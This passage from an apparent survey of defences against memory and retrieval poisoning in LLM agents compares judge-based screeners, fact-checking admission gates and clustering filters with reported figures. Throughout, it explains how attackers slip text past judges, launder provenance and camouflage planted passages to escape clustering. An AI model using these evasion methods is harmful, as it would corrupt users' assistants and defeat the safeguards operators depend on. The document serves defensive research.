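
In the formula $R = P_\theta(X, C)$, the attacker writes some or all of $X$. The model reads $X$ and the instructions $C$ together as text, so an email can contain a sentence meant for the judge, such as a claim that the security team has already approved the new address.

Al Masoud and colleagues' survey of the field describes several stronger attacks on judges. Some append a short phrase that raises the score of almost any text, and a phrase found using one model often works on another. Judges that give absolute scores, as AM-Sentry's do, are easier to manipulate this way than judges that compare two texts. Committees of judges built on different models resisted attacks better than any single defence, but did not stop them all.

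More capable models also seem harder to manipulate into reversing a verdict. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) tested models that judge scientific papers, using text designed to win acceptance. Commercial models mostly kept their rejections, although some scores rose. Open models changed their verdicts more often. A score increase that leaves a paper rejected could still be enough to put a memory over AM-Sentry's threshold.

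S3's second judge offers some protection because it works from the scores and the source record and apparently never reads the entry, so the attacker's text can't influence it directly. But without the text, it can't check whether a false address deserved its high score for harmlessness. Torres and colleagues tested only attackers who were unaware of AM-Sentry, and they acknowledge that an adaptive attacker may evade the checklist and the retrieval screen.

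### Scores that change

A fixed threshold works only if a given score always means the same thing. Under S2, the stranger's workflow message had a vulnerability of 0.56. If the judge had scored its type as 0.75 instead of 0.70, the vulnerability would have reached 0.60 and S2 would have rejected it.

The same judge can be fairly consistent across repeated runs. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade student essays at a temperature of 0.7, the randomness setting Torres and colleagues also used. Most models gave reproducible scores after a single run. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found much less consistency on MT-Bench, a set of varied open-ended questions. Even the most consistent model gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Neither study tested memory screening, so AM-Sentry's consistency is unknown.

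An attacker could exploit random variation by sending several emails. If each payload had an independent 15% chance of getting past S3, at least one of five would get through 56% of the time. The real risk may be lower, because the 15% average could come from a few scenarios where the payload always gets through and many where it never does.

Changing the judge's model can have a larger effect than rerunning it. In Sunkavalli's tests, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points out of 1,000. A similar shift in S3's vulnerability score would take an entry from 0.70 to 0.57, and S3 would reject it. Regrading the same 20 essays after each update reliably detected four of the five version changes, and a memory system could regrade a fixed set of entries in the same way. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that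 rewording the prompt also changed scores, and that on text tasks it did so more for smaller models than for larger ones.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B was consistent 97.3% of the time when it rescored the same answers, but its scores on reasoning tasks correlated only 0.08 with human ratings. Averaging many runs of such a judge would make its scores more stable without correcting its mistakes.

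### Losing the source

The source is the most useful information AM-Sentry adds, but the judge may not always receive it. The protocol for S2 lists only the candidate entry as input, so the judge may have to infer the source from the text. The assistant may already have rewritten that text in a way that hides the source.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a web page tells the agent to resume a certain workflow when it sets up a monitor. The model that condenses the page into a memory records this as the user's workflow. Under S2, attributing the workflow to the user raises the origin score from 0.2 to 1.0 and lowers the vulnerability from 0.56 to zero. The vulnerability of an instruction rewritten this way would fall from 0.8, which S2 rejects, to zero, which it admits.

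In Xu and colleagues' tests on tasks from AgentDojo, models presented outside content as the user's own history or as an established workflow in at least 95.8% of cases. The researchers had prompted the models to write helpful memories but had not told them to track sources. A better prompt might help, but the researchers recommend that the system record the source in a field the model cannot edit. Each claim then gets no more authority than its least trusted source. They enforce this limit when the agent is about to act, so the agent can use a memory derived from a web page to inform an answer but not to authorise a payment. No unauthorised high-risk action passed in their tests, which assumed that the source and risk labels were correct.

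Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, identifies two further ways outside text can gain false authority. A trusted tool can repeat it, for example when the company's own search tool returns a sentence from the attacker's page. The attacker can also make a claim look corroborated by repeating it through several sources that appear separate. A system that relabels text after either event would trust the claim more than it should. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey that classes GhostWriter as a failure of admission, adds that checking the wording at retrieval cannot recover source information the system discarded earlier.

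Even a correct label records only where a statement came from. *Utility Under Attack* tested a write-time screener on 360 plainly worded false memories, such as a statement that a user with 20 playlists had 15. The screener refused none of them, although it caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test.

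## SAGE-Mem: checking a claim against evidence and earlier memory

A screener can catch a false address for Anna only by comparing it with something other than the email it came from, such as a company directory, the public web, the language model's own knowledge or the entries already in memory. SAGE-Mem, a write-time defence that Pandey (2026) presents in *Before It Persists*, treats a claim as true only after independent sources have supported it.

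### From a claim to a decision

A fact-checking screener splits a candidate entry into claims that can be true or false separately. It then looks for evidence on each claim and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Based on that result, it admits, rejects or holds the claim.

Suppose an assistant has read a travel article and an email. It proposes to store "Bulgaria uses the euro and is outside the Schengen area" from the article and "Anna now uses her Westbrook address" from the email. The Schengen area is the group of European countries without border checks between them.

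| Claim | Evidence | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria uses the euro | The European Central Bank's list of euro countries | Supports | Admit |
| Bulgaria is outside the Schengen area | The EU's list of Schengen countries | Contradicts | Reject |
| Anna now uses her Westbrook address | Public web | Silent | Hold |
| Anna now uses her Westbrook address | Company directory, which lists her old address | Contradicts, unless the directory is out of date | Hold |

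If the assistant accepts or rejects the Bulgarian entry as a whole, it will either store a falsehood or lose a true statement. The directory would give the same result for Anna's address even if the announcement were genuine and nobody had updated her record yet, so the assistant needs new evidence, such as from a phone call to a number it already had.

Splitting an entry into claims can also remove its limits. If Anna writes that she will use another address until Friday, the claim "Anna uses that address" is true when the screener checks it but false by Saturday. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that genuine records of successful work could lead agents to behave badly when they applied the records outside their original setting. Changing the order in which an agent combined the same records could also change what it did later, and checking each record for truth would miss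 both problems.

### Evidence first, belief later

SAGE-Mem separates evidence from belief. An admission gate first decides what the system writes to memory. An observation may enter as evidence, which records only that some source made a claim. The system promotes the claim to a belief if it has enough support, the supporting observations are independent, and nothing conflicts with it. At retrieval, a filter uses each memory's source to decide whether that memory may support the assistant's reasoning.

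Applied literally, this rule would hold back both the false address and Anna's genuine one, because in each case only one email supports the change and the old address conflicts with it. A second email from the same sender would not count as independent support. An updated directory would, but the conflict would remain until the system retired the old address.

Pandey built two test sets that contain both images and text. LoCoMo-Adv adds unsupported statements to LoCoMo, a collection of ten very long conversations, to test whether they become beliefs. MM-BrowseComp-Adv plants false content in the page text, image text and image captions of web browsing records. It uses five kinds of attack, and a narrower version uses only two, both of which try to overwrite an answer. In the table, MMA is a defence that acts at retrieval, and BrowseGuard is a stricter version of SAGE-Mem's write policy for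 browsing.

| Test | Method | Harmless tasks completed under attack | Attacks written to memory | Attacks successful at retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | MMA | 65.5% | 100% | 15.8% |
| Conversations | RSum | 41.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Conversations | SAGE-Mem | 41.8% | 0.4% | At most 0.2% |
| Browsing, five attacks | SAGE-Mem | 19.8% | 25.5% | 56.4% |
| Browsing, five attacks | BrowseGuard-Extended | 9.5% | 3.7% | 36.9% |
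| Browsing, two attacks | SAGE-Mem | 17.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Browsing, two attacks | BrowseGuard | 15.3% | At most 0.3% | At most 0.2% |

The entries marked "at most" come from tests in which no attack succeeded. After zero successes in $n$ trials, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so a bound of 0.2% implies roughly 1,500 trials.

On conversations, 0.4% of attacks entered memory with SAGE-Mem, against 100% with MMA, which doesn't try to keep them out. The fairer comparison is at retrieval, where attack success fell from 15.8% to almost zero, but the agent also completed 36% fewer harmless tasks. SAGE-Mem did only slightly better than RSum, another method in the comparison. The workshop abstract of *Before It Persists* reports results at a "conservative" setting, where no attack succeeded and the agent completed 46.0% of harmless tasks, against 64.2% for the retrieval-time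 baseline. These figures count completed tasks, so they don't give the share of legitimate entries that SAGE-Mem rejected.

SAGE-Mem's general rule was much less effective on browsing, where it stored nearly two thirds of the overwriting attacks. BrowseGuard blocked all 388 attempts with a small loss of performance, but the agent completed only 16% of these tasks even without an attack, so it had little to lose. Against all five attacks, the extended version halved the number of tasks completed, and more than a third of attacks still succeeded at retrieval.

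### When the reference is silent or out of date

No public source can confirm that a user prefers aisle seats. A screener that rejects every unsupported claim would lose most of a personal assistant's useful memories, while one that accepts every claim the evidence neither supports nor contradicts would store any false claim about private matters. The user is the best authority on their own preferences, but not on another person's address, such as Anna's.

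The model's own knowledge, which TrustRAG also uses at retrieval time, is no more useful for checking private facts and can be wrong about public ones. For example, GPT-4o-mini, which many of these studies use, came out in 2024, so a check against its knowledge could reject the true statement that Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026.

*SMSR* (2026) tested a check that generates one answer with memory and one without, and uses the one without memory if they differ. Planted policies about a fictional company succeeded in only 3.8% of 450 attempts. According to the paper, the model had no way to verify the company's policies, so the check always flagged the attacker's version. A genuine company policy would probably trigger the same disagreement, and the check would then discard the information the user had stored.

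### Old memories and legitimate updates

Earlier memory can help protect the assistant, as the correct patient records did in Sunil and colleagues' hospital test. But Anna's old address would contradict her new one whether the announcement was true or false. If the assistant always trusts the oldest entry, it can never learn that she has moved, but if it always trusts the newest, an attacker can replace her address with a single email.

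*Presentation, Not Mechanism* argues that a system tracking changes over time needs to mark facts that a later event has replaced. It also allows for conflicts where no single answer is justified. Storing an update without marking the old fact as replaced may not be enough. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested whether memory systems use the valid version of a changed memory. LightMem retrieved only the old version in 71% of cases. A-MEM retrieved both versions in 99% of cases, but answered correctly in only 24% of those.

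The order in which claims arrive can also favour an attacker. If the first address an assistant stores for a new colleague is false, the colleague's real address will later look like the inconsistent one. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents a shared memory and then had a model answer questions from that memory alone. When the memory held one false claim and no competing true one, the model repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of tests. When a true claim was also present, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 tests and both answers in another 29%. A check that rejected the later true claim as inconsistent would remove this protection.

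*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a separate system despite the similar name, instead keeps both claims and ranks them by the authority of their source. A user's own statement, for example, carries more authority than an email. When retrieved claims conflict, the system lets the claim with the most authority stand and marks the others as contested. If the leading claims have equal authority, it marks them all as contested and the assistant reports the disagreement.

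SAFE-Mem also stops the assistant from using an address that appears only in an email, unless the user's request contains that address or the user has asked the assistant to remember it. So neither of Anna's announcements could redirect a contract without the user's involvement, though the assistant could still report what each email said.

### Why copies are weak evidence

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) presents GovMem, a policy for agents that store lessons from their work. GovMem groups observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event and counts each group once, just as five websites that repeat one press release count as one piece of evidence. It then looks for evidence against the claim, checks the conditions under which the claim holds, and promotes the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

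They tested the policy on 120 candidate memories from their own project, which people had labelled as safe to store or not.

| Policy | Unsafe share of promoted memories | Safe memories promoted | Candidates sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check source and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| Send all non-independent evidence to a person | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
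| GPT-5.5 judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |

GovMem promoted only 31 memories, one of them unsafe. The much simpler rule of reviewing everything that lacked independent support was about as safe and promoted nearly twice as many good memories. On the 35 candidates held out for a final test, 11.1% of the memories GovMem promoted were unsafe (95% interval, 0% to 37.5%). In a further test, human reviewers judged none of 133 candidates from outside coding agents safe to promote automatically, including 11 that had passed the policy's verification check.

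Li, Wang and colleagues compared several admission policies in their shared-memory experiment. They used invented facts and sources, and set in advance which sources copied from which. These are the results when all six agents used Claude Opus 5.

| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among cited sources | 67.2% | 52.9% |
| Language-model judge | 47.3% | 43.5% |
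| Two independent sources | 25.0% | 10.8% |
| Authoritative type of source | 12.0% | 34.8% |

Only the check on source type admitted true claims more readily than false ones. It relied on each source's label and failed when a reworded copy of a falsehood carried the label of an official register. The model that answered from memory then repeated the falsehood in 70% of cases. The rule requiring two independent sources caught word-for-word copies but admitted 72% of the false claims that came with a reworded copy.

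A version of the independence rule that was given perfect information about who copied whom rejected every copy, but it still admitted 95% of false claims with independent support, compared with 90% of true ones. Two sources can be independently wrong, or an attacker can control both.

The same benchmark includes a fixed test closer to ordinary fact-checking, with 400 cases drawn partly from published collections of claims that people have already checked. A judge using Claude Opus 5 admitted 7.7% of the claims it should have withheld, compared with 23% to 29% for judges using three smaller open models. However, it chose the prescribed action in only 41% of cases, largely because it kept more than half of all claims out of the shared memory. It wrongly admitted fewer claims mostly because it was more cautious, so the result gives little reason to think it was better at telling true claims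 from false ones.

### A-MemGuard's comparison between memories

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares memories with one another instead of with outside sources. It targets entries that look sensible alone but cause harm in a particular situation. The paper's example is "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which becomes dangerous when a phishing email arrives.

It works at retrieval time. For a request $q$, the system fetches several memories $m_1, \dots, m_K$, normally four. The model explains separately how each memory bears on the request, and the system reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations, $\rho_i$. It then gives each chain a score for how far it departs from the others and drops $m_i$ if

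$$S_{div}(\rho_i, \{\rho_1, \dots, \rho_K\}) > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. If three memories lead the assistant to check an email's sender and one leads it to act at once, the last should stand out.

The system saves each rejected chain as a "lesson" in a separate store. Before the assistant acts on a plan, the system compares the plan with these lessons and has the model revise it if it resembles one. This should stop a bad decision from becoming a precedent for later ones. But if the check wrongly rejects a good memory, the lesson store preserves that error too.

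Wei and colleagues claim to cut attack success by over 95%. The table shows where that figure holds for AgentPoison attacks on a hospital-records agent and an agent that answers general questions. DPR and REALM are retrieval methods.

| Model and retriever | Hospital, retrieval stage | Hospital, final outcome | General questions, final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% to 2.1% | 100% to 36.2% | 36.0% to 23.3% |
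| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% to 2.1% | 100% to 12.8% | 28.2% to 18.0% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% to 2.1% | 100% to 36.2% | 48.1% to 42.9% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% to 0% | 100% to 6.4% | 53.8% to 34.4% |

The cut exceeds 95% at the retrieval stage on the hospital agent, but in none of the eight final outcomes. The hospital percentages are almost all multiples of 1/47, so there were probably 47 test cases, and the 2.1% would be a single case. Against MINJA, which plants entries through ordinary queries, attack success fell by 62% with GPT-4o-mini and 65% with Llama, but roughly one attack in four still succeeded.

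The effect on ordinary work varied. With GPT-4o-mini and DPR, accuracy on harmless hospital requests fell from 83.0% to 71.3%, while accuracy on general questions rose from 63.0% to 76.7%.

In all these tests, most of the memory was assumed to be genuine. Under that condition, retrieving more memories helped. With Llama and DPR, raising the number retrieved from two to eight cut final attack success on the hospital agent from 42% to 4%. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard fails against an attack that floods the store with consistent forged entries, because the forgeries become the consensus.

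### Facts without a reasoning path

Comparing lines of reasoning makes most sense when several memories record how the assistant handled similar requests. A stored fact contains no reasoning to compare. If the user asks the assistant to send Anna a contract, the four closest memories might be her address, her job title, her holiday dates and her preference for PDFs. The model can write an explanation for each, but the last three don't help check whether the address is right. If the memories also include her old address, the genuine new one may be the outlier.

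Li, Kang and colleagues tested A-MemGuard on a memory of extracted facts, with four facts retrieved at a time. They used the attacks from MPBench and counted an attack as successful if the assistant's later answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory. They measured accuracy on 1,540 questions about the original LoCoMo conversations.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, A-MemGuard | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, A-MemGuard |
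|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 13.1% | 50.2% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 7.1% | 50.4% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 18.7% | 44.2% | 20.1% |

Attack success fell by 18% to 55%, and two of the models lost more than half their correct answers. This fits the objection about facts but doesn't prove it, because the attacks also differed from those in the original tests and GPT-4o-mini lost almost no accuracy. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) found a similar problem with company documents. A-MemGuard blocked 8 of 10 genuine regulatory texts and missed half the planted entries written in the style of policy.

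Li, Wang and colleagues adapted the consistency check to run when an entry is written, comparing each candidate with its cited sources and the closest existing beliefs. It still missed most false claims because they agreed with the sources they cited. It rejected 18% of false claims from agents using Llama and at most 1% from agents using the other three models. With Claude Opus 5, it withheld a third of the true claims and rejected none of the false ones. The tests in *MemPoison* show that a candidate can also be consistent with everything in memory and become harmful only in combination with a later entry.

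## TrustRAG: removing clusters of near-identical passages

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed *TrustRAG* for attacks such as PoisonedRAG, which plants several passages for each question. TrustRAG drops passages that are too similar to one another, whereas A-MemGuard drops the memory that differs most from the others. Both filter what the system has already retrieved for a question.

### Why planted passages lie close together

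PoisonedRAG generates all its passages for a given question with the same language model, varying only the randomness setting, so they tend to be rewordings of one another. Each passage also has to resemble the question, or the retriever won't fetch it.

Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, prove that resembling the question limits how far apart the passages can be. If $n$ passages have embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $c$, and the question has embedding $q$, then

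$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x_j - q \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x_j - c \rVert^2 + \lVert c - q \rVert^2.$$

The left-hand side is the passages' average squared distance from the question, and the first term on the right is their spread around their own centre. The last term can't be negative, so the spread can't exceed the average squared distance. An attacker who moves the passages very close to the question therefore also moves them close to one another.

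The same equation applies to legitimate passages. Several accurate articles that closely match the same question must also be close to each other, so a tight cluster doesn't show that anyone planted it.

### Stage one: clustering and shared wording

TrustRAG's first stage uses the K-means algorithm to sort the retrieved passages, normally five, into two groups. The algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each passage to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

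K-means produces two groups even when every passage is honest, so TrustRAG also checks whether the passages in a group share their wording. It uses ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the usual balanced version is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

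For example, "Anna now uses her Westbrook address for all mail" and "For all mail Anna now uses her Westbrook address" have nine words each and share a sequence of six, which gives (2 × 6)/(9 + 9), or 0.67.

Zhou and colleagues set the thresholds at 0.85 for cosine similarity between embeddings and 0.25 for ROUGE-L. Presumably, the filter removes a group of passages when its average scores exceed both thresholds.

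Suppose a company's assistant retrieves five passages, A to E, for the question "What is Anna's address?" An attacker wrote A, B and C, which give the false Westbrook address, while D and E are genuine. The table shows invented cosine similarities.

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| B | | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| C | | | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| D | | | | 0.71 |

K-means puts the attacker's passages, A, B and C, in one group and D and E in the other. The similarities within the attacker's group average 0.93, above the 0.85 threshold. If those passages also share enough wording, TrustRAG removes all three. D and E stay because their similarity is 0.71.

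Suppose instead that the attacker had planted only A and the other four passages were genuine. K-means might group A with D, but the two would share little wording, so TrustRAG would keep both. Zhou and colleagues intended this because they preferred to keep a lone planted passage at this point rather than lose the genuine passages grouped with it.

### Stage two: comparison with the model's own knowledge

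The second stage uses a language model in three steps. The model first answers the question from its training alone, in fewer than 50 words, or reports that it has no answer. It then combines this response with the remaining passages into a summary, under instructions to leave out passages that are irrelevant, conflict with the rest, contain manipulative instructions, or give a specific answer without context. Finally, it compares the summary with its first response and chooses which to rely on.

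This can expose a false claim about a well-known fact, but a model has no prior information about Anna's address. If it correctly outputs that it has none, the second stage can only compare the passages with one another. The rule against answers without context could even remove a genuine company directory entry, since a directory typically lists names and addresses without explanation.

With both stages, answering took a little over twice as long as ordinary retrieval-augmented generation in Zhou and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

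### What each stage stops

The table gives results for PoisonedRAG against Mistral-Nemo-12B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Attack success is the share of questions to which the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Planted passages per question | No defence | Stage one only | Both stages | Accuracy with both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 54% | 13% | 74% |
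| 2 | 78% | 5% | 3% | 78% |
| 3 | 90% | 6% | 4% | 79% |
| 4 | 93% | 12% | 4% | 79% |
| 5 | 97% | 8% | 4% | 75% |

Clustering accounted for most of the reduction in attack success when the attacker had planted at least two passages. Against a single passage, clustering reduced attack success only from 68% to 54%, and the second stage reduced it further to 13%. Across the three datasets and three models that Zhou and colleagues tested, a single PoisonedRAG passage still succeeded against both stages in 4% to 18% of cases.

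Stage one detects planted passages much better when there are at least two of them. Zhou and colleagues report its F1 score, which combines the share of removed passages that were planted with the share of planted passages that were removed. With two or more planted passages, the score ranged from 67% to almost 100%, depending on the dataset, the number of passages and the embedding model. With one, it was between 2% and 10%.

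Giving the model its own knowledge to compare against matters most when the attacker plants a single passage. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, removing this component raised attack success with one planted passage from 9% to 34% on Natural Questions, from 18% to 32% on HotpotQA and from 11% to 35% on MS-MARCO.

Removing the clustering step also raised the success rate of a single planted passage on HotpotQA from 18% to 34%, but it made no difference on MS-MARCO. The HotpotQA result is harder to explain because the clustering step rarely detects a lone passage.

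The accuracy figures also need care. When an attacker planted five passages for each HotpotQA question, those passages filled almost all the retrieval slots, so removing them left the model with almost nothing to read. Mistral-Nemo still answered 75% of the questions correctly, compared with 57% when the researchers asked it without retrieval. Different prompts might explain the gap, which the paper doesn't discuss.

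### How many honest passages it removes

Zhou and colleagues found that clustering removes legitimate passages even when there is no attack. Without the ROUGE-L check, stage one removed about half of them, as expected from a method that always splits the passages into two groups and discards one. With the check, it removed 12% to 33%, depending on the dataset and embedding model.

Cheng and colleagues, who developed the competing filter RAGuard, found higher losses. In their tests with no attack, TrustRAG flagged 20.5% of honest passages on Natural Questions, 33.1% on HotpotQA and 47.2% on MS-MARCO. Under attack, it flagged between 52% and 74% of honest passages.

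| PoisonedRAG attack on | Planted passages missed | Honest passages flagged | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5.9% | 55.2% | 56.2% |
| MS-MARCO | 7.9% | 67.3% | 75.2% |
| HotpotQA | 1.6% | 68.6% | 76.5% |

Cheng and colleagues also report a "detection accuracy" of 92% to 98% for TrustRAG in these three tests. They define this measure as the share of all passages classified correctly, but their figures equal 100% minus the share of planted passages missed. The figures therefore leave out false alarms, which are TrustRAG's main weakness in these results.

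The share of honest passages lost seems to depend heavily on how researchers implement TrustRAG. On HotpotQA with no attack, Zhou and colleagues' figures imply that stage one removed 18% to 24% of honest passages, while Cheng and colleagues report 33% and Jung and colleagues report 13%. The teams used different questions, and possibly different embedding models or settings.

### Fictional news and the model's prior knowledge

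Discarding passages barely lowers measured accuracy if a model can answer without them. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of Zhou and colleagues' questions correctly without retrieval and 71% with it, so a filter that discarded every passage would have lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. TrustRAG raised accuracy to 82%, perhaps because it told the model to use its own knowledge alongside the passages.

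Jung and colleagues therefore tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, whose questions concern people and events invented by a language model. NeoQA's text is distributed in encrypted form to keep it out of training data. A model can't have learned the answers beforehand, so it has to find them in the retrieved articles. The table compares results on NeoQA and HotpotQA, using Llama 3.1 8B and no attack.

| | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
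|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without retrieval | 3.28% | 37.20% |
| Accuracy with ordinary retrieval | 29.13% | 49.10% |
| Accuracy with TrustRAG | 5.79% | 43.70% |
| Retrieved passages that TrustRAG removed | 91.48% | 12.78% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG left an average of less than half a passage per question and eliminated 90% of the accuracy gained from retrieval. On HotpotQA, it lowered accuracy by only 5.4 percentage points, but that was 45% of the 11.9 points retrieval had added.

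Changing the similarity threshold didn't solve the problem. Jung and colleagues tried ten values between 0.10 and 0.99, and accuracy on NeoQA never exceeded 12.62%. Even at 0.99, TrustRAG removed 64% of passages. That many honest articles were probably not 99% similar, so the code may remove the tighter group even when its similarity is below the threshold. That would also explain why clustering without the ROUGE-L check discarded about half of the honest passages in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

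NeoQA is probably an especially difficult case. Its 1,440 articles cover only 12 fictional timelines, about 120 each, so a question is likely to retrieve several accounts of the same event. A collection as broad as Wikipedia would usually return more varied passages. But many company knowledge bases also hold many documents about the same projects, and, as with NeoQA's fictional events, the model has no prior knowledge of them.

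### Passages written to avoid clustering

Zhou and colleagues tested whether they could get planted passages past TrustRAG by using different prompts to vary the passages' style and reasoning. On HotpotQA with five planted passages per question, stage one had removed nearly all of the earlier, less varied passages. With the varied versions, half of the retrieved passages left after stage one were planted. Attack success against both stages rose from 4% to 18%.

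The second stage alone held attack success to 22% in the varied test, so clustering contributed only four percentage points. But on Natural Questions, the retriever fetched just 29% of the varied passages. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker would struggle to write passages different enough to escape clustering but similar enough to mislead the model.

Jung and colleagues' CamoDocs attack makes this trade-off less severe. It mixes false statements with harmless text on the same subject, and changes some of the harmless wording to spread out the passages' embeddings. The passages don't include the target question, which also makes them harder to detect by searching for copied questions. The attacker needs an embedding model to guide the changes, but it doesn't have to be the target system's.

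Against TrustRAG, CamoDocs succeeded on 29.1% of HotpotQA questions with Llama 3.1 8B, while PoisonedRAG succeeded on 8.2%. Spreading out the embeddings raised CamoDocs' success rate from 11.5% to 28.7%, which accounts for most of the difference. In a check of 100 answers, human reviewers counted 26 successful attacks and the automatic judge counted 29, so the result doesn't depend much on the judge.

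TrustRAG was still the best of the seven defences that Jung and colleagues tested against CamoDocs. On the same questions and model, the other six allowed 53% to 76% of attacks to succeed. TrustRAG's figure was lower partly because it removed so much text, both legitimate and false, and relied on the model's own knowledge.

The camouflaged wording often reads like nonsense, and the passages had an average GPT-2 perplexity of about 400 on HotpotQA. A statistical filter may therefore flag some passages that pass TrustRAG, although such filters can also flag harmless names and technical text.

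Jung and colleagues also replaced K-means, which forces every passage into a group, with DBSCAN, which groups only densely packed passages and can leave the rest ungrouped. DBSCAN treated at least 95% of the passages as isolated and formed no group tight enough to trigger removal. It therefore missed the CamoDocs attack, which succeeded in 37% to 39% of cases.

### SeCon-RAG and GuardRAG

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) tries to keep more useful text by assessing the meaning of documents as well as clustering them. It extracts the entities, intentions and relations in the question and the documents, and uses them to decide which documents are relevant enough to keep. A later step checks for contradictions between the question, the possible answers and the retrieved text. Assessing relevance can help keep legitimate documents that clustering would otherwise remove, but it protects less against a passage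 that an attacker wrote specifically for the question.

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes more changes to the clustering itself. Like RAGuard, it fetches extra passages, in this case ten instead of five. If two passages have a similarity of at least 0.98, it keeps only the higher-ranked one. It then puts each remaining passage in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups until those left are too far apart. Unlike K-means, this method doesn't need the number of groups fixed in advance.

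GuardRAG sets the distance limit separately for each question. It finds each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and places the limit in the middle of the largest gap. A cosine similarity $s$ corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2-2s}$, which gives the following values for the five passages about Anna.

| Passage | Nearest passage | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.35 |
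| B | A | 0.35 |
| C | B | 0.37 |
| D | E | 0.76 |
| E | D | 0.76 |

The largest gap is between 0.37 and 0.76, so the limit is about 0.57. A, B and C merge into one group, while D and E remain separate. GuardRAG would not have merged any passages if the limit had been above 0.702, a value that Jiao and colleagues calculated from clean passages.

GuardRAG considers only groups of three or more for removal, and it removes at most one. When several qualify, it chooses the group with the highest score

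$$S = \cos(q,\mu) \cdot \log(n+1) \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's centre, $n$ its number of passages, $\sigma$ their average distance from the centre, and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. A large, tight group close to the question scores highest. GuardRAG has no second stage and doesn't need a language model for the filtering.

GuardRAG reduced attack success from 77% to 6% on HotpotQA, with five PoisonedRAG passages per question and Llama 2 13B as the model. Accuracy rose from 30% to 88%, and GuardRAG removed 3% of unpoisoned passages. Jiao and colleagues didn't compare GuardRAG directly with TrustRAG or test it on NeoQA, so it is unclear how much better than TrustRAG it would do on NeoQA's fictional news.

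GuardRAG was tested against two attacks designed to avoid its clustering. One divided the five planted passages into a group of three and a group of two with different meanings. GuardRAG removed 99% of these passages, and only 6% of attacks succeeded. But GuardRAG removes only one cluster, and never a cluster of two, so the five passages must nearly always have ended up in the same cluster. The other attack used feedback from GuardRAG to choose more widely spread passages. It succeeded in 23% of cases, and accuracy fell to 64%.

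Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that GuardRAG may miss an attack with only a few planted passages. Two would normally escape removal because they fall below the minimum group size. When Zhou and colleagues tested Mistral-Nemo without a defence, two planted passages were enough to mislead it on 78% of HotpotQA questions. Two might have less influence among GuardRAG's ten passages, but Jiao and colleagues report results only for attacks with three or five planted passages.

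The other limitation TrustRAG acknowledges is that honest passages that agree closely can resemble a coordinated attack. The paper measures this by adding harmless text to clean search results.

| Search results | Honest passages removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 11.4% | 90% |
| With near-identical copies of correct passages | 27.2% | 90% |
| With paraphrases of correct passages | 35.6% | 72% |

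Removing copies did no harm because one version remained. Paraphrases passed the duplicate check but were still similar enough to form a group, so GuardRAG often removed the whole group, including the correct answer.

### Applying clustering before storage

None of these researchers tested clustering as a way to screen entries before storage, and much of the method depends on having a question. The system uses the question to select the five or ten passages it compares. Without one, a screener would have to search the whole store, where splitting millions of documents into two groups would achieve nothing. GuardRAG's relevance score and the first step of TrustRAG's second stage also need a question.

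A screener can still compare a new document with its nearest neighbours in the store. If five passages target the same question, they will tend to lie close together even if the screener doesn't know the question. This would work best when the whole batch arrives at once. If an attacker adds the passages over several months, there is no cluster to find when the first one arrives, so the screener would have to recheck older documents each time a similar one appeared.

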